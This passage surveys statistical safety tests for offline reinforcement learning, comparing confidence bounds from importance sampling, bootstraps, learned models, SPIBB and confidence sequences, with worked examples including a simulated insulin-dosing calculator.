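If a classifier has a 5% error rate, its per-example errors have a skewness of about 4, and their mean over 4,000 examples has a skewness of 0.07. In the ten-step example, if every episode has a return of 1, the weighted returns have a skewness of about 27. Their mean over 4,000 episodes has a skewness of 0.43, and reducing that to 0.07 would take about 170,000 episodes.

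With 4,000 episodes, the 95% lower bound is too high in about 2% of data sets and the 95% upper bound is too low in about 12%, whereas each should fail in 5%. The error rates differ because the mean and the standard deviation rise and fall together. A data set with too many all-A episodes has a mean that is too high, but its large standard deviation brings the lower bound back down. A data set with too few all-A episodes has a low mean and a small standard deviation, so the estimate looks precise and the upper bound is too low.

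A test that weights harmful episodes and computes an upper bound will therefore release unsafe policies too often. Weighting safe episodes and computing a lower bound makes the test too cautious. But the lower bound also fails too often when the two policies are nearly identical and harm is rare, just as the t test did for a classifier with 50 data points. In that case the weights are close to 1, most scores are 1 and a few are 0, and the long tail is on the low side.

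Negative returns cause the same problem. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, found that approximate lower bounds from importance sampling were overconfident until they rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a simulation to measure the error rates of three 95% lower bounds. The simulation drew between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a long upper tail, and repeated this 100,000 times. As in Thomas's similar simulation, the exact truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound exceeded it in well under 5% of trials with small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap bound's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

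Thomas and colleagues chose this gamma distribution because its tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but its skewness is only 1.4. The weighted returns in the ten-step example are much more skewed, and the mean of 7,300 of them is as skewed as the mean of 20 draws from the gamma distribution. The simulation therefore shows the direction of the t bound's error but is little help in judging how many episodes are enough when the policies differ a lot.

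### The bias-corrected bootstrap

A bootstrap resamples the one available data set to estimate how much a mean varies between data sets. The simplest version draws m weighted returns at random from the original m, with replacement, and averages them. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the 5th percentile of the averages as the 95% lower bound.

The version that Thomas and colleagues used, called BCa for "bias-corrected and accelerated," changes which percentile to read off. It uses the percentile

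Φ( z₀ − (1.645 − z₀) / (1 + a · (1.645 − z₀)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled means that fall below the original mean, and would be 0 if that share were one half. The correction a measures skewness by leaving out each data point in turn and recording how the mean changes. If both are 0, the formula gives the 5th percentile.

In the ten-step example, with 4,000 episodes in their expected proportions, both corrections are about 0.07, so BCa uses roughly the 9th percentile. Its lower bound is about 0.76, compared with 0.69 for the t bound and 0.74 for Gaffke's exact bound. Here the t bound is looser than Gaffke's and lacks its exact guarantee, so there is little reason to use it for lower bounds on nonnegative weighted returns. It remains useful for estimates with no known lower limit, which Gaffke's method cannot handle.

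BCa is slightly tighter than Gaffke's bound, but it has no guarantee at any fixed sample size. It resamples the observed episodes, so it can't produce one that the data lack. In the 2% of data sets with no all-A episodes, the resampled data sets have none either, and an upper bound will be far too low.

In tests by Thomas and colleagues, the truncated bound was the best exact alternative to these methods. On Mountain Car, it first led to a better policy with 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search, while the BCa versions could find improvements with as few as 50. The observed rate of unsafe releases was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on a grid problem and an advertising problem. However, the advertising results come from only ten trials, and a low rate may also mean that the search seldom proposed an unsafe policy.

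### Intervals around self-normalized estimates

Self-normalized importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, varies much less than the ordinary estimator but is biased toward the old policy. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a lower bound that accounts for both the variation and the bias at any sample size. It covers only single-step decisions (contextual bandits). With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of 2 or more, the new policy's expected reward is at least

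B · (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

where n is the number of decisions. For 95% confidence, x is about 3.7. The term ε allows for random variation in the weights and grows as the effective sample size falls. The factor B is at most 1 and corrects the bias. The last term allows for chance in which situations arose. To compute ε and B, the algorithm repeatedly redraws actions from the old policy for the recorded situations. This requires the old policy's probabilities but no model of the rewards.

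The proof requires exactly one correct action in each situation, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others. The original version of the paper didn't have this restriction, but Kuzborskij and colleagues found an error in the part of the proof that dealt with the bias. They don't know whether the original result holds.

Their main simulation generated a data set of 10,000 decisions 100 times, with an effective sample size of 655. All four finite-sample bounds they compared were valid every time, and theirs was considerably tighter than the others when the allowed error probability was 10% or less. Empirical likelihood, which has only a large-sample guarantee, came very close to the true value on average but failed too often when the user asked for high confidence.

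They also used the bounds to choose among three policies on eight real classification data sets. Choosing the policy with the highest self-normalized bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on each data set, compared with 0.21 to 0.71 for empirical likelihood. On two of the data sets, every confidence bound was uninformative at δ = 0.01, so they used δ = 0.05 for those two.

These comparisons predate the proof of Gaffke's bound. Suppose an episode has one step, action A is always safe and B is always harmful, and, as before, the old policy picks A with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9. The new policy's true safe rate is then 0.9. With 4,000 episodes in which the actions occur in their expected proportions, the formula of Kuzborskij and colleagues gives a lower bound of about 0.73, while Gaffke's bound on the ordinary weighted scores gives 0.88. So a low-variance estimator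 doesn't guarantee a tight bound, because the inequality used to bound it can be loose. Kuzborskij and colleagues describe extending their method to whole episodes as promising but challenging.

### Resampling with a learned model

A model of the environment can replace the long products of importance weights. For the clinic that sees a new patient at each step, a model needs only the harm rates of A and B, and 4,000 ten-step episodes contain about 20,000 uses of each. With importance weighting, the same 4,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 28.

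Hanna and colleagues combined models with the bootstrap. Their method draws episodes with replacement, fits a model of how actions change the state, and simulates the new policy in that model to estimate its return. It repeats this many times and takes the 5th percentile of the estimates as the lower bound. A second version uses the model only to reduce the variance of a self-normalized doubly robust estimate.

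The experiments covered Mountain Car and CliffWorld, where a moving point must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Both versions generally needed less data than bootstraps based on importance sampling alone to approach the new policy's true return. On Mountain Car, their error rates were far below 5%, except with only two episodes of data.

A model can be wrong about what follows an action that does not appear in the data. More data can fix this if the old policy sometimes takes that action. But if no model of the chosen form can match the environment, the estimate converges to a wrong value.

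In the two-step example, suppose the model ignores the first action when it predicts what happens at the second step. The estimated harm rate is then 0.45 instead of 0.81, as it is with state-frequency ratios when the log omits that action. With 4,000 episodes, the bootstrap's 95% upper bound would be about 0.47, so the policy would pass a test with a 50% limit. Resampling cannot reveal this error because the model fitted to each resampled data set also ignores the first action.

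Hanna and colleagues tested such a mismatch in CliffWorld by fitting a model with the wrong polynomial terms to its linear dynamics. The lower bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. This did not compromise safety, but they warn that the bound can also end up too high. They derived a limit on the model's bias, but it depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

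They recommend the doubly robust version when it is unclear how good the model is, since its estimate still converges to the true value. The purely model-based version may be the only option when nobody knows the old policy's action probabilities, as with records of doctors' treatment decisions. They recommend exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* covers problems with a limited number of states and actions. Its method fits a single model by counting transitions, then uses it to simulate many data sets under the old policy. It estimates the new policy's return from each data set, and the spread of these estimates gives the interval. The method can use fragments of episodes, because the model can join a transition from one fragment to a transition from another. The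 paper proves that the coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, converges to the chosen level as data accumulate if the old policy sometimes visits every state and action that the new one needs.

In a ten-step problem with two states, the method's 95% intervals from 100 episodes had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value in 93 of 100 trials. Resampling whole episodes gave a width of 1.53 and a coverage of 92%.

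A second problem, Cliff-walking, was harder. The agent receives −1 for each move and −50 for falling off a cliff, and the environment often pushes it in a random direction. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true return of the near-optimal new policy when a more random policy generated the data.

| Episodes | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
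| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |

The paper concludes that its method consistently outperforms episode resampling when samples are small and the policies differ, but these figures don't support that for Cliff-walking. The model-based intervals weren't reliably narrower there either. At 100 episodes, their average width was 96, compared with 67 for episode resampling. Using the intervals in a safety test would also require knowing how often they missed on the dangerous side, which the paper doesn't report.

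### Adding simulated episodes and correcting for their error

A model can also generate extra episodes. If we mix them with the real ones without correction, the interval becomes very narrow, because simulating many episodes takes little compute, but it centers on the model's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that use real episodes to correct the simulated ones.

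Their main method, DR-PPI, estimates the new policy's average return. It splits the data in half, fits a generative model to one half, and simulates episodes under the new policy. The estimate is

mean simulated return + mean of [ w(H) · G(H) − mean simulated return from the same start ]

where the second mean runs over the real episodes H in the other half, w(H) is the importance weight, and G(H) is the return. The method then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. A normal approximation gives the interval.

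If the model's predictions are 10 points too high, the first term is 10 points too high and the correction is 10 points too low. The errors cancel, so the coverage converges to the chosen level even if the model is wrong. But the correction still contains the full importance weights. The model's contribution to the correction depends only on how an episode starts, so the model can remove only the variation that the starting situation explains. In the ten-step example, where all episodes start alike, the interval would be as wide as with importance sampling alone.

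Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on inventory control, a simulation of sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot, and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The table shows the widths of 95% intervals from a normal approximation.

| Problem | True value | Importance sampling | Real and simulated episodes mixed | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −429 | 1,930 | 55 (missed) | 1,918 |
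| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Robot | 1,976 | 282 | 152 (missed) | 282 |
| Potassium | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Mixing the episodes without a correction gave intervals that missed the true value on all four problems. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value, but they were clearly narrower than importance sampling's on only one problem, sepsis. DR-PPI's coverage was between 96% and 98% over 25 or 50 repetitions per problem.

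The method still needs accurate action probabilities for the old policy. In the inventory problem, the old policy took each of 11 actions with probability about 0.09. When the estimated probabilities were off by 0.01, coverage fell from 96% to 90%, and when they were off by 0.02, it fell to 82%. Mandyam and colleagues also sometimes cap the largest weights, which introduces a bias that their theory doesn't include.

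One proposal is to compute intervals with both DR-PPI and importance sampling and use the narrower one, with a rigorous rule for choosing left to future work. This would be risky in a safety test, because choosing between two intervals can double the failure probability. When the importance weights are skewed, an interval may also be narrow because the most important episodes are missing from the data.

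The second method, CP-Gen, estimates the return from one starting state. It uses conformal prediction, which finds a range that contains a new observation with a chosen probability. CP-Gen finds this range for the difference between the returns of a real episode and a simulated one, then adds it to the mean simulated return. Its coverage was between 92% and 98%.

However, a range that contains 95% of the differences doesn't necessarily contain their mean. Suppose 2% of real episodes cause harm and the model never simulates harm. If harm counts as 1, the difference is 0 in 98% of pairs and 1 in the rest. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are both 0, so the interval would put the harm rate at 0. Mandyam and colleagues argue that this kind of coverage is enough because the policy's value is itself an average. But it isn't enough for rare harms, which are often what a safety test has to detect.

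### Changing the policy only where data are plentiful

The methods above take any new policy and try to bound its return. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead restrict the new policy to changes that the data can support. In their method, SPIBB, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the old policy (the "baseline") rather than resampling.

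The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action's count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old policy. The remaining probability goes to whichever action with enough data looks best in a model fitted to the data. Suppose the old policy takes four actions in some state with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and only the first two have enough data. The new policy keeps the 20% and the 10% and gives the other 70% to whichever of the first two looks better in the model. If no action has enough data in any state, the algorithm returns the old policy, so it always has a policy to return.

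With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = ( 4V / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V the largest possible size of the return, and γ the discount factor. The last term is the new policy's advantage in the fitted model. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon, so if V stays fixed, the data requirement grows with the square of the horizon rather than exponentially.

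The constants in the formula are nevertheless very large. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems is a five-by-five grid with four actions and γ = 0.95. With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action in every state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which introduced a more flexible version, used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because it seemed the best compromise. At that threshold, the first term is about 180, although no two returns can differ by more than 2. The formal guarantee is therefore too loose to be informative at practical thresholds, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

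Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets per setting and measured both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than the competing methods on both. A variant that is also allowed to lower the probability of rarely observed actions has no guarantee, yet it was usually even safer. One competing method, based on importance-sampling bounds, performed best with δ = 0.9, but that setting allows a 90% chance of failure, so it hardly works as a safety test.

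SPIBB's guarantee also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that matters for the future. The algorithm needs the old policy's action probabilities, although *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when they are estimated from the data.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended the approach to several returns, such as one for performance and one for safety. The user chooses how to weigh them, but the new policy must not be worse than the old one on any of them. Building on the more flexible version, they allow small changes even where data are scarce:

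Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − β(a | s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions in state s. The function e(s, a) bounds the model's error for that state and action, and shrinks as the count grows. In addition, no change may make any objective worse according to the fitted model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then loses at most ε · V / (1 − γ) on any objective. Adding objectives barely weakens the guarantee, because e grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

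This guarantee is also weak in practice. Satija and colleagues tested ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with γ = 0.99, for which the guarantee allows losses of up to V, 10V and 100V. No loss can exceed 2V, so the guarantee rules out possible losses only when ε = 0.01.

The experiments used 100 random ten-by-ten grids, where the agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. The data sets had 10 to 2,000 episodes, and δ was 0.1. A method that optimized only the weighted sum of the two returns often made one of them worse, however much data it had. Both the new algorithm and one based on importance sampling with a t bound kept their failure rates below 10%. With ε tuned on a single grid, the new algorithm found larger improvements from the same data.

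Another experiment used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, divided into 750 states with 25 possible treatments. One return measured survival and the other penalized treatments that doctors had rarely used. When the user cared only about survival, the unconstrained method raised the estimated survival return from 65 to 98 but doubled the penalty for rare treatments. A value of 98 out of 100 would mean almost every patient survived, which suggests the estimate was unreliable. The constrained algorithm reached 66 and kept the penalty at the doctors' level.

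The policies also differed in the treatments they recommended. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those 722 states. The two constrained policies that differed most from the doctors' policy recommended them in 93 and 134. Satija and colleagues stress that none of these policies is ready for use in a hospital.

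The table compares the methods, with Gaffke's bound as the exact alternative.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke's lower bound | Independent episodes, known action probabilities, nonnegative scores | Exact at any sample size | Grows exponentially with the horizon when the policies differ |
| Student's t | Known action probabilities, nearly normal mean | Approximate | Similar to Gaffke's bound |
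| BCa bootstrap | Known action probabilities, data that include the important rare episodes | Approximate | Slightly less than Gaffke's bound in the ten-step example |
| Self-normalized bound | Single decisions, known action probabilities, one correct action per situation | Holds at any sample size | More than Gaffke's bound in the one-step example |
| Bootstrap with a learned model | A model of the right form | Approximate, and lost at any sample size if the form is wrong | Less than importance sampling in two test problems |
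| Bootstrap for tabular problems | Few states, all fully observed, and an old policy that covers the new one | Correct in the limit | About 500 episodes in Cliff-walking |
| DR-PPI | Accurate action probabilities, but the model may be wrong | Correct in the limit | Usually about as much as importance sampling |
| SPIBB | Few states, all fully observed, and a known old policy | Loss of at most ζ with high probability | Millions of observations per action and state in theory, about 10 in experiments |
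| Multi-objective SPIBB | Same as SPIBB | Limited loss on every objective with high probability | 10 to 2,000 episodes in the grid experiments, where the formal guarantee was weak or empty |

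## Choosing the candidate and reusing the data

A safety test is valid for any candidate, so the search for a candidate affects only how often the algorithm releases one and how good the released candidate is. The search is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the policies that look best on the selection data often have the widest confidence intervals on the safety data.

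### Predicting the result of the test

The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues predicts the upper bound that the safety test would compute for each candidate model. It takes the mean harm on the selection data and adds a margin based on the size of the safety data. If the predicted bound is within the limit, the model's score is its squared error. Otherwise, the score is a number larger than any possible squared error, plus the amount by which the bound exceeds the limit. The search minimizes this score, so any model predicted to pass ranks ahead of every model predicted to fail.

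The algorithm is designed to predict a larger margin than the test will use, as is the code in UMass' *Coding Environment Setup*, a programming tutorial. Suppose there are 1,000 selection points and 4,000 safety points, the limit on harmful errors is 5%, and the test uses Hoeffding's bound. The margin is 1.9 percentage points, so a model passes if its error rate on the safety data is at most about 3.1%. If accuracy conflicts with safety and the search uses the same margin, it will choose a model with a rate of almost exactly 3.1% on the selection data. The model's true rate is probably higher, because the search favored models that happened to make few harmful errors on those points, so it would fail the test more often than not. If the search doubles the margin, the model it chooses must have a rate of at most 1.1% on the selection data. Even if that model's true rate is 2%, it will almost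 certainly pass.

A search over policies can use the same kind of prediction, but the margin depends heavily on the candidate. In the example below, episodes last ten steps, the old policy picks actions A and B with equal probability, and the return is the share of steps with action A. The table shows approximate 95% lower bounds for four new policies, calculated from the true variance of their importance-weighted returns.

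| New policy's probability of A (its true return) | 800 safety episodes | 4,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The old policy's return is 0.5. With 800 episodes, the best of the four policies would fail a test that requires at least that return, while the other three would pass. The search therefore has to balance a policy's quality against its distance from the old policy, and with more data it can choose a policy further from the old one.

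The search can also exploit lucky episodes. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each episode's return is 0 or 1, so every policy has a true return of 0.5. From 200 episodes of selection data, the search can pick one with a return of 1 and propose a policy that always repeats its ten actions. If no other episode has the same actions, this one gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the others get 0. The self-normalized estimate of the policy's return is then 1. The ordinary estimate is 5.1, although no return can exceed 1, and the t formula predicts a lower bound of 0.90 for a test with 800 episodes. In the actual test, there is a 46% chance that none of the 800 episodes has those ten actions, in which case the estimate is 0. The policy almost never passes the test, so the search has wasted the data.

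In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, the algorithm looks for a good range of settings for an insulin calculator. The search shrank the range until only a few of the recorded days had settings inside it. Penalizing small ranges did not fully solve the problem, so the developers kept the size of the range constant.

### Mixing the new policy with the old one

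In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the episodes into the selection data and four fifths into the safety data. Their search maximizes

f(π) = estimated return of π, if the predicted lower bound is at least ρ; otherwise, the predicted lower bound

where ρ is the return that the user requires. The estimate is self-normalized because a lower variance matters more here than a lack of bias. They don't inflate the predicted margin. To limit overfitting, they search only among mixtures of a new policy π and the old policy β:

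μ(a | o) = α · π(a | o) + (1 − α) · β(a | o)

With α = 0.5, an action that had a probability of 0.4 under the old policy has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 under the mixture. In the table's example, an equal mixture of the old policy and the policy that picks A with probability 0.9 picks A with probability 0.7. With 800 episodes, this raises the lower bound from 0.22 to 0.60. Mixing also makes it harder to exploit lucky episodes. An equal mixture of the old policy and the policy that repeats one episode gives that episode a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, instead of 1,024.

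The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the selection data into up to 20 parts, searches for the best mixture on all but one of them, and computes f on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and averages the results. A policy that just repeats a lucky episode does badly on the part left out, so a value of α that permits such policies gets a low average. The algorithm then reruns the search on all the selection data, using the α with the highest average. The guarantee is the same for any α because none of these steps use the safety data.

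Cross-validation, the more careful search, made it possible to find an improvement on Mountain Car using the exact bound with 400 episodes instead of 900. With 5,000 episodes, all three types of bound led to an optimal policy even without it. Cross-validation takes much more computing time and helps mainly when data are scarce, so Thomas and colleagues used it only until the policy first changed.

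### How importance sampling can favor the worse policy

Even an unbiased estimator can rank policies wrongly most of the time. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show this in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* with a chain of ten states. Moving left gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the first state. Moving right gives nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each move right gives 10. The old policy moves left or right with equal probability for 200 steps. One new policy moves left 99% of the time, and the other moves right 99% of the time. The second earns nearly nine times as much, but the importance weights have the same distribution for both.

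With 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling still gave the first policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and self-normalized importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. The second policy gets its rewards through long runs of moves to the right, which the old policy rarely makes, so its estimate is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. These errors cancel on average, but a choice between two policies depends on which estimate is higher in the one available data set.

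Importance sampling can also favor policies that do well in short episodes, because long episodes multiply more ratios and usually have tiny weights. In another example from Doroudi and colleagues, half of the episodes had 2 steps and half had 80. A policy that did well in the long episodes had a true return of about 40 but a median estimate of 0.01, while one that did well in the short episodes had a true return of 1.4 and a median estimate of 0.98. Doroudi and colleagues worry about this in educational games and dialogue systems, where a bad policy may make users leave early. They propose computing a separate estimate for each episode length and combining the results, which helped in their simulations but has no guarantee.

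Doroudi and colleagues also derive a condition under which importance sampling picks the better of two policies at least half the time. Suppose both policies have a largest importance weight of 357, as in the ten-step example, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the policies' true returns differ by 0.4. The condition then requires about 1.1 million episodes. The condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so it is probably much stricter than necessary.

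This bias doesn't affect the validity of a safety test, which uses new data to compare a single candidate with a fixed limit. But it may lead the search to pick a mediocre policy to test when a much better one was available. A method that releases the policy with the best estimate without testing it has no protection against the bias.

### Capping the distance from a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues also combine a new policy with an old one, but they use the same data to choose the combination and to justify it. Their method, Conformal Policy Control, starts from a policy π₀ whose expected loss is known to be acceptable. It caps the new policy's probabilities at a multiple κ of the safe policy's:

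π_κ(a | o) ∝ min{ π(a | o), κ · π₀(a | o) }

Suppose the safe policy takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the new policy with 10%, 20% and 70%. With κ = 2, the cap reduces the 70% to 20%. The three probabilities now add up to 50%, so the method doubles them to get 20%, 40% and 40%. A very small κ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy.

The method starts with the smallest κ and increases it until a cautious estimate of the loss exceeds the user's tolerance, then takes the last value before that. Estimating the loss for every κ and taking the largest that looks safe would favor values whose estimated loss happens to be too low. The cautious estimate is a weighted average of the recorded losses and one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. If no κ passes, the method uses the safe policy.

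For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) · ε

where ε measures how much κ would change, in relative terms, if one data point were different. With a tolerance of 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.95%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical version approximates them.

This guarantee limits the average harm across data sets and has no δ. By Markov's inequality, an average harm of at most 0.25% implies that the harm exceeds 5% in at most 5% of data sets. A user who wants a Seldonian guarantee with a 5% limit and δ = 0.05 would therefore need a tolerance 20 times stricter than the limit, unless more is known about how the harm varies.

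An average is a natural target in one of their experiments, which searched for good sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon became infeasible. The method kept this share under control, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible sequences. An infeasible sequence only wasted an evaluation, which is much less serious than dangerously low blood sugar in a patient.

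### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

In the diabetes simulation of Thomas and colleagues, a calculator recommends how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

A physician proposes a range for each of the two personal settings, CF and CR, and the calculator draws a random pair from these ranges every day. The algorithm looks for smaller ranges that work better for this patient without making low blood sugar more common. Each day is one episode with one random choice, so its weight is a single ratio instead of a product of many ratios.

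The 27 candidates were fixed in advance, each covering a quarter of the physician's original area. Every day whose settings fall within a candidate's area gets the same weight, so the basic estimate for that candidate is the average over those days, or about 19 days when there are 75 days of data. Thomas and colleagues then reduced the variance further with a model of a similar patient. The model was useful for this even though its own best settings would often have caused dangerously low blood sugar.

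With so few candidates, the algorithm didn't need to split the data. It tested all 27 on every recorded day and divided δ by 28, to cover the 27 candidates and the estimate for the current settings. In large samples, this makes each margin about 1.8 times as wide as in a single test, so the algorithm needs about three times as many days. With 1,000 candidates, it would need five to six times as many days as a single test. Dividing δ can be a reasonable alternative to splitting the data, if nobody uses the data to draw up the list of candidates.

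The algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, while a baseline that chose the candidate with the highest estimated return, without a safety test, often did. The algorithm always released new ranges once it had five to six months of data. The baseline's proposals became safe in at least 95% of trials only after about 75 days. By then, the algorithm was also releasing new ranges frequently, so the safety test required little extra data.

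The improvement came with slightly more time at high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, every candidate either broke the constraint or lowered the expected return. The algorithm correctly returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials.

The Seldonian Toolkit version used a different simulator and patient, and searched over all positions of a fixed-size range. It released its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to release one every time. It had no violations in 100 trials per data size, whereas its baseline still had some with 100 days. However, its safety limit was calculated from 5,000 simulated days with the original ranges, nearly 14 years of data that no real patient could provide. The earlier algorithm estimated the harm from the current settings using the same limited data,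 and its test accounted for the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Testing more than once

Suppose a candidate fails, and the analyst adjusts it and tests it again on the same safety data. If the analyst learns only that each candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, dividing δ by the planned number of tests is enough to preserve the guarantee. The third test, for example, happens only after two failures, so the selection data alone determine which candidate would be third. But if the analyst also sees the bounds, or studies the episodes that caused the failure, the next candidate can adapt to the safety data, and dividing δ by the number of tests is no longer enough.

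Another approach uses algorithmic stability, which limits how much the choice of policy can depend on any single data point. A stable choice can't closely fit the chance features of one data set. *SNPL* (2025) uses stability to choose a policy and give high-probability guarantees from the entire data set, without splitting it. The paper tests the method on personalized delivery of text messages. The ε in Conformal Policy Control's guarantee also measures stability.

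Collecting more data and testing the same candidate again is a separate problem, because the sample size then depends on the earlier results. If a policy is exactly at the limit, one t test in a large sample passes it 5% of the time. A second test after doubling the data raises the chance that it passes at least once to about 8%. Ten equally spaced tests raise it to about 17%, and if testing never stopped, the policy would eventually pass.

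Confidence sequences solve this problem. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value v with 95% probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence provides an interval for every sample size t, such that

Pr( L_t ≤ v ≤ U_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

The analyst can therefore check the results after every episode and stop at any time. The betting bounds described earlier can provide such a sequence.

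In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) derive confidence sequences for single-step decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Their method doesn't require knowing the largest possible importance weight, and it allows the behavior policy to change in response to earlier results. The support condition still applies, which rules out learning algorithms that always choose one action deterministically. The tradeoff is a somewhat wider interval at any given sample size t. The interval from one of their formulas narrows in proportion to √(log log t / t), only slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√t.

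*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) proposes "gated deployment," in which the current policy collects data until a new policy's lower bound exceeds the current policy's value, and the operator then deploys the new one. The data used to design the new policy can't be used in its confidence sequence, and if several policies are waiting, they have to share δ. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues to search for the best policy.

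Releasing a policy also changes the data available for the next test. In the ten-step example, suppose the algorithm first releases the policy that picks A with probability 0.7. Evaluating the 0.9 policy on episodes from the 0.7 policy gives a mean squared weight of 5.7, compared with 141 on episodes from the original policy. With 800 new episodes, the lower bound for the 0.9 policy is about 0.78 instead of 0.22. Releasing an intermediate policy can therefore allow the 0.9 policy to pass a test that it would fail using the original policy's episodes. Supervised learning has no such effect when every stored point has a known answer.

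Daedalus, the incremental algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, takes advantage of this. Its first version discards its safety data after each release. The second, Daedalus2, keeps the data, which are then no longer independent of later candidates. Suppose the first safety episodes happen to show high returns after left turns. A policy that often turns left is then more likely to pass the first test and be released. That policy produces the next selection data, which may lead to a second candidate that also turns left. Reusing the first safety episodes to test the second candidate would count the same lucky returns twice.

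Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2, because its tests use more and more episodes. On Mountain Car with 200 episodes, a single round of search and testing with approximate bounds reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached 0.7 to 0.86. The unsafe release rate of under 0.6% mentioned earlier also comes from Daedalus2, so reusing the data did no visible harm there, but this doesn't prove that reuse is safe on other problems.

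Even the first version limits the probability of an unsafe release to δ only for each test separately. Over k tests, the probability of at least one unsafe release can be as high as kδ, and with twenty independent tests at δ = 0.05 it could reach 64%. To limit the total to δ, a user can run the first test at δ/2, the second at δ/4, and so on, but the tenth test then has a margin about 2.4 times as wide as a test at the full δ. In the experiments, every candidate had to beat the *original* policy's return, so a later release could be worse than the one it replaced without violating the guarantee.

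### When no candidate passes

In reinforcement learning, the policy that produced the data is always available as a fallback. It satisfies a relative constraint, but it may exceed an absolute limit. In that case, returning No Solution Found still counts as safe even if, for example, a patient stays on a treatment that does too much harm.

Keeping the current policy also provides more data for the next attempt, but only if that policy varies its actions. If the insulin calculator used the same CF and CR every day, ten years of records would not show how other settings work. The organization therefore has to accept some random variation in its decisions while it waits, and that variation may do harm.

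A supervised algorithm may be training the first model for a task, so returning No Solution Found can leave the user with no model at all. This is workable for a university that can go on reading applications by hand, but not for a product that needs a classifier to function. The user can, however, keep collecting labeled examples without deploying a model.

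## Safety tests that run the new policy before release

A safety test needs importance weights only when nobody can try the new policy before approving it. If the algorithm can run the new policy without causing harm, the test can use episodes from that policy, so every weight equals 1 and the formulas for independent data points apply directly. In the ten-step example with a new policy that is always safe, 4,000 episodes from the old policy gave a lower bound of 0.74 on the safe rate, so the harm rate could have been as high as 26%. With 4,000 episodes from the new policy, none of them harmful, the exact 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.07%.

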